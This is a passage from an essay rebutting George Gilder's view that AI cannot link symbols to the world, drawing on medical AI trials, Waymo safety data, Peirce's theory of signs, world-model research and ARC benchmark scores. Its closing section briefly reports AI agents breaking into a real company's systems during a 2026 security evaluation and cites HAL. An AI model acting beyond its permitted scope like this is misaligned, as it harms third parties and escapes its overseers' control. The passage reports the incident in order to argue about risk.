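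A written case is closer to a closed domain than a patient is. Somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings to record and established the diagnosis, and the case does not change while the reader thinks. AI does very well on such cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests. The system was right about 80% of the time and the physicians about 20%, though the physicians had to work without colleagues or reference books. The exercise tested more than memory, because choosing which questions to ask is part of a doctor's work. But the results do not show how the system would do with a patient who forgets a symptom or has two diseases at once.

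*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned each woman to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer in each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest risk.

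When the radiologists read these images, nobody knew for certain which women had cancer. The researchers waited to see who developed cancer before the next screening, and counted those cancers as missed. By that measure, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening detected 73.8%, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

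The disease could depart from the software's map, and the trial measured how often it did. Mind Matters' argument therefore doesn't explain much, because diseases don't always follow the rules for radiologists either, and the radiologists who used AI missed fewer cancers. But radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests. The trial shows AI working well as a tool, which is all Gilder thinks it can be, and did not test the software alone.

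### Driverless cars

The driving example also comes from Mind Matters, which again cites no page of the book. The site says that to assume reliable links between maps and territories is to assume that reality will "always phone the computer's map" when something changes. It connects this assumption with the hope for cars that can drive anywhere.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without a human ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions, and it must be able to stop safely on its own. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Mind Matters reported in 2020 that companies such as Waymo were making progress with Level 4 because the car "works within a fully mapped environment". That assessment has held up, since Waymo's cars are still Level 4.

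Gilder's argument leaves out what a self-driving car does with its map. Before Waymo opens in an area, it prepares a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. On the road, the car compares this map with what its laser scanners, cameras and radar detect to work out its exact position. The map contains no pedestrians or other cars, so many times a second the car must find them with its sensors, predict where they will go and choose a path. Because the car keeps checking the road, if it detects roadworks where the map shows an open lane, it can go round them and report the change to the rest of the fleet.

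*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed study comparing the company's crashes with those of human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The main results, listed in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, include 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. The 2018 *Quanta* article quoted by Mind Matters had listed cyclists among the hazards that were difficult for driverless cars.

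In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent study of Waymo's cars. They had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, according to TechSpot, and 81% fewer that caused injury, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. The injury figure is close to the 80% reduction that Waymo's researchers had found over the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The two studies used different methods, but there is no sign of errors accumulating as the cars drive more.

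Waymo says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It served 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The service is still Level 4, and the statistics cover only streets that Waymo judged its cars ready for.

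Self-driving cars can still fail in unusual situations. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup was facing one way and moving another. The incident illustrates Gilder's point that machines sharing one interpretation repeat the same errors, since two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake within minutes. The correction was shared too, because Waymo updated the software in every car.

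Waymo's cars also sometimes ask people for help. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's count they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights. But some cars first asked remote staff to confirm what they saw. A backlog of requests left cars waiting, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. In those cases a human mind was connecting the map to the world, as Gilder says one must. But Waymo responded by changing the software so that the cars would need to ask less often.

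### Who chose the measurements and goals

Gilder's claim that people supply the map is stronger if it means that people choose what a system measures and what it aims for. The builders of AIFS chose its variables partly because they were useful to customers such as wind and solar companies. They also decided how much each kind of error should count in training, and gave less weight to errors high in the atmosphere. Moldovan and colleagues call their balance between realistic-looking forecasts and low average error a "subjective compromise". Weather data alone can't determine whether a missed heatwave is worse than a false alarm, because that depends on what a warning costs and whom it protects.

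In the mammography trial, people decided what to X-ray and what to count as cancer. They also chose detection as the goal, which is not quite the same as benefit, because some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient. Mind Matters makes the related argument that there is no "correct" way to tell a patient near the end of life that more treatment may only make their remaining time less pleasant. A more accurate prognosis would help in that conversation, but it would not determine what the patient should want.

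Waymo's passengers choose where to go, and the company decides which streets to serve. The crash statistics also depend on how people classify crashes. Streetsblog USA suggests that San Francisco's weaker result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

A weather forecaster or a taxi driver also pursues goals that somebody else set, with instruments that somebody else built, and nobody concludes that they cannot deal with the world. Choosing a goal is also different from keeping a map accurate, and once the goal is fixed, these AI systems keep their maps accurate largely by themselves.

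People are also doing less of the preparation. ECMWF is testing a version of AIFS that learns directly from instrument readings, without reconstructions of past weather or the analysis that normally starts a forecast. It processes the latest 30 hours of readings in six-hour blocks to estimate the current weather, then forecasts from that estimate. Its developers still choose the instruments and plan to add microwave imagers soon.

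## Language models: connecting words to things

Thermometers and car sensors respond physically to the things they measure. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text, and the word "egg" has no physical connection with eggs. The claim that a machine can connect symbols with things by itself is therefore harder to defend for language models than for weather forecasts.

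On pages 37 and 38 of *Gaming AI*, Gilder argues that AI cannot connect words to things because there is always a gap between a symbol and its object, and denying the need for an interpretant does not remove it. Mind Matters quotes his warning that the gap then "fills up with noise", which he says includes hidden assumptions, bias and manipulation.

As an example of such noise, Mind Matters cites the economist Gary Smith on meaningless patterns in large datasets, such as a link between Bitcoin's price and the share prices of cardboard box makers. If a program compares Bitcoin's price with 1,000 unrelated series and accepts any link that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it will accept about 50 by chance. Smith says AI cannot tell which patterns mean something, but a program can test the 50 on fresh data, and only two or three are likely to survive. A person who knows that boxes have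 nothing to do with Bitcoin can reject the link sooner.

In Mind Matters' example, someone looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12". Suppose instead that a camera on a packing line counts the eggs and a machine removes any carton that holds eleven. The count then affects what happens to the eggs even though nobody is looking. Gilder could answer that the count still means something only to the people who installed the machine. Whether he is right depends partly on what an interpretant is, and Peirce used the word more broadly than Gilder does.

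### Peirce's theory of signs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* illustrates the theory with a molehill, which is a sign whose object is the mole. The interpretant is the understanding the molehill produces, that there is a mole about. The entry adds that an interpretant is more properly a translation or development of the original sign, and can itself be a sign. If a gardener who sees the molehill shouts "Mole!", a neighbour may then interpret the shout.

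Peirce defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", but in 1908 he called those words "a sop to Cerberus", meaning a concession to his readers, because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Interpreter and Interpretant • Selection 2* (2024) reprints the passage. *Signs Becoming Signs* quotes another remark, in which Peirce found thought even "in the work of bees, of crystals".

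Other passages in Peirce suit Gilder better. Semioticon's *The Philosophic Significance of Signification* (2023) argues that Peirce wanted to explain signs without reference to human intelligence, but that his many attempts never became one clear theory. In one of them, from about 1897, he used the word "sign" only when some interpretant is "a cognition of a mind". He also wrote that without an interpretant, a bullet hole would still be a sign of a shot, but a spoken word would no longer be a sign. Gilder can therefore cite Peirce for the view that words need an interpretant, but he cannot safely cite him for the view that the interpretant must be human.

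The philosopher Catherine Legg, in *Peirce and Generative AI*, applies the theory to language models. For her, an interpretant consists of further uses of a sign for the same object. If she discovered a bright pink beetle and named it, the name would become a genuine sign only once other people used it for similar beetles. She thinks early AI programs failed because their programmers tried to fix the meanings of symbols in advance, with handwritten facts and rules. Gilder makes a similar complaint about the symbol system of the program. Language models, however, extract relationships that no author meant to record in the text. An early system of this kind represented each word as a list of numbers. Taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a result very close to the numbers for "queen".

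Legg still doubts that language models fully interpret signs. Peirce distinguished symbols, which have meaning by convention, from indices and icons. An index is directly connected to its object, as a pointing finger is. An icon shares its object's structure, as a map of Australia shares the country's shape. In her view, language models handle symbols very well but lack indices and icons. Without indices, nothing ties their text to particular things, which is why ChatGPT invented false answers. Without icons, they lack the structure that rules out contradictions. For example, ChatGPT told two researchers that Romeo commits suicide, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play.

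She concludes that current language models cannot be inquirers in their own right, but she hopes engineers will build something better. Gilder thinks no engineering could help. Her draft dates from early 2025, and its evidence on logic is now old, including a test on which GPT-4 scored 64% in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although the program that checked the proof could also catch Claude's mistakes along the way.

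Peirce said that the parts of an icon are related to one another in the same way as the parts of its object. Korzybski said nearly the same about a correct map. Researchers can therefore test whether language models lack icons by looking for maps inside them.

### What a model learns from text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to reduce the average surprise in Shannon's sense. The model also represents each word with numbers that depend on its context, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan".

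*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently varied data may teach a model how the things described behave. Programmers don't specify what the model learns this way. But a model could also predict text well from patterns in how words are used, without anything like a map.

Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this in 2023 with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts that listed only the moves, such as "E6", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model had 25 million adjustable numbers and proposed legal moves more than 99% of the time.

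The researchers then looked for the board inside the model by training a probe, a simple program that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. A later probe, which classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", was right more than 99% of the time. When researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, the model's moves changed too. To test whether the model had memorized games, Li and colleagues retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes. It still performed well on positions it could not have seen.

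Othello-GPT had learned from the names of moves to represent a board it had never seen. But Othello is a closed domain in which a list of moves completely determines the board, and no amount of English text determines the state of the world in that way. Ordinary text does contain a good deal of geography, and in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a rough map of the world in the internal activity of language models.

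A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a model does with a new task. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the planets' coordinates. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force of gravity at each point. A model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the forces, but this one predicted them poorly, and the law its predictions implied changed with the data.

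The same paper reports a related weakness in Othello. When models had to learn new tasks from a few examples, they tended to generalize based on which moves were legal rather than on the board itself. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a model that relies on the moves will confuse those boards.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training the model had no information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. After 20 billion tokens of training, it had only partly learned the order. A measure of how well its internal numbers matched the true positions reached 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

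Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would do less harm, and limited how many past positions it could use. With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the whole path, much as Kepler had. With a short one, it developed a representation of Newton's forces. Newton's laws explain why a short history is enough. Over a small time step Δt,

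next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and gravity determines the acceleration from the current position.

People chose all three changes, and the short history reflects a known feature of Newton's mechanics. Gilder could fairly count this as human help, but people helped the model learn the map without giving it the law of gravity.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models can use the maps they form while reading a prompt. Lepori and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model may be unable to use these maps in its later predictions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use them.

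### What people still contribute

The text itself is the largest human contribution. People have dropped eggs and written about what happened, so a model can learn from the text that eggs break when they fall. Those people had already connected the words with the things. This is the best argument for Gilder's recent statement that AI depends on human intellect "to explore the world". But most people also rely on others' reports to know that Antarctica is cold. The important difference is that a person can go and check, which a model with only text cannot do.

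People also judge models' answers. In a common method, they compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. This rewards answers people like, which are not always true. Legg quotes OpenAI's admission in 2022 that there was "currently no source of truth" during this part of ChatGPT's training. Developers have since added many tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must pass tests. People choose those tasks but don't have to judge each answer.

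### The ARC test

In his 2026 review, Gilder supports his view of AI's limits with Frey's discussion of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system acquires skills for unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gilder writes that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, with GPT-4 at around 5%.

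The scores rose sharply at the end of that period. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used much more computing power. Chollet and his colleagues have since made two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores from 2026:

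| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on what a model can retain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Even the lower score is twice the best score in July.

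GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, using its own shorthand for objects and plans. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. In the setup with preserved reasoning, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate trial that let it write code, it built a program for one maze game to compare its predictions with what happened. The game's responses gave the model something like the indices that Legg found missing, because they depended directly on the state of the game and could show that the model's map was wrong.

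These results undercut Gilder's use of the test. He cited the low scores as a sign that machines lack the creativity that new skills require, but by this measure they no longer lack it. The results do not show that machines can cope equally well outside games, however. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games are also closed domains whose rules the player has to find.

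### Brains also receive only signals

The Independent Institute's reviewer applies Gilder's argument to a program that labels images. The program takes in pixels and learns to produce the right labels, but the reviewer says it contains no meaning or interpretation. A brain also receives signals rather than the objects themselves. When a person looks at eggs, light reaches the retina, which sends electrical pulses along the optic nerve. If having only signals prevents a computer from connecting "12" with eggs, it should prevent a person from doing so too.

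To answer this parity objection, Gilder needs a relevant difference between brains and computers. His answer is that minds are more than physical processes, a view the reviewer considers the crux of the debate. The reviewer quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that artificial general intelligence "must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". That argument fails if human intelligence depends partly on something non-physical.

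A weaker premise could also answer the objection. The philosopher John Searle held that the brain physically produces consciousness, but that running a program is not enough to produce it, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. Gilder could not easily adopt this position, because he rejects the materialist view of the mind. The position would also leave open the possibility that some other kind of machine could think.

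Gilder replies that consciousness comes before thinking. In the Hoover Institution interview, he criticized computer scientists who expect consciousness to emerge once machines compute fast enough. "If you don't understand consciousness, you don't understand thinking," he said. He described computers as "systems of gates, of dumb components". A single neuron is a dumb component too, so this description does not distinguish computers from brains unless brains have something besides neurons and other physical parts.

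Gilder is right that nobody has explained how physical processes produce consciousness, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence that they don't. And even if human thinking begins with consciousness, people can respond to some of their surroundings without being conscious of them. In an experiment published in 2008, a man whose visual cortex had been destroyed walked along a cluttered corridor and avoided obstacles that he was not aware of seeing.

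### Whether a machine must understand to be dangerous

Gilder argues that because AI does not understand, it poses no threat. In the Hoover Institution interview, Robinson raised the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his spaceship. Gilder answered that machines do not think and "don't know anything". But the shut door endangers the astronaut whether or not HAL understands anything, just as a virus can kill people without knowing what a person is.

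In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR. The incident shows that AI systems can act effectively on the world outside a test, but it does not settle whether the agents understood what they were doing.

Gilder could reply that people built the agents, set up the evaluation and failed to contain them. That matters for deciding who is responsible, but a tool that its owners fail to control is still dangerous. His own argument also gives a reason for concern, because if hidden assumptions and bias fill the gap between symbols and objects, a machine that acts on its map will sometimes act on serious mistakes. A lack of understanding would make machines safe only if it also made them ineffective, but a machine can be very good at breaking into computers and still badly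 misjudge when it should.
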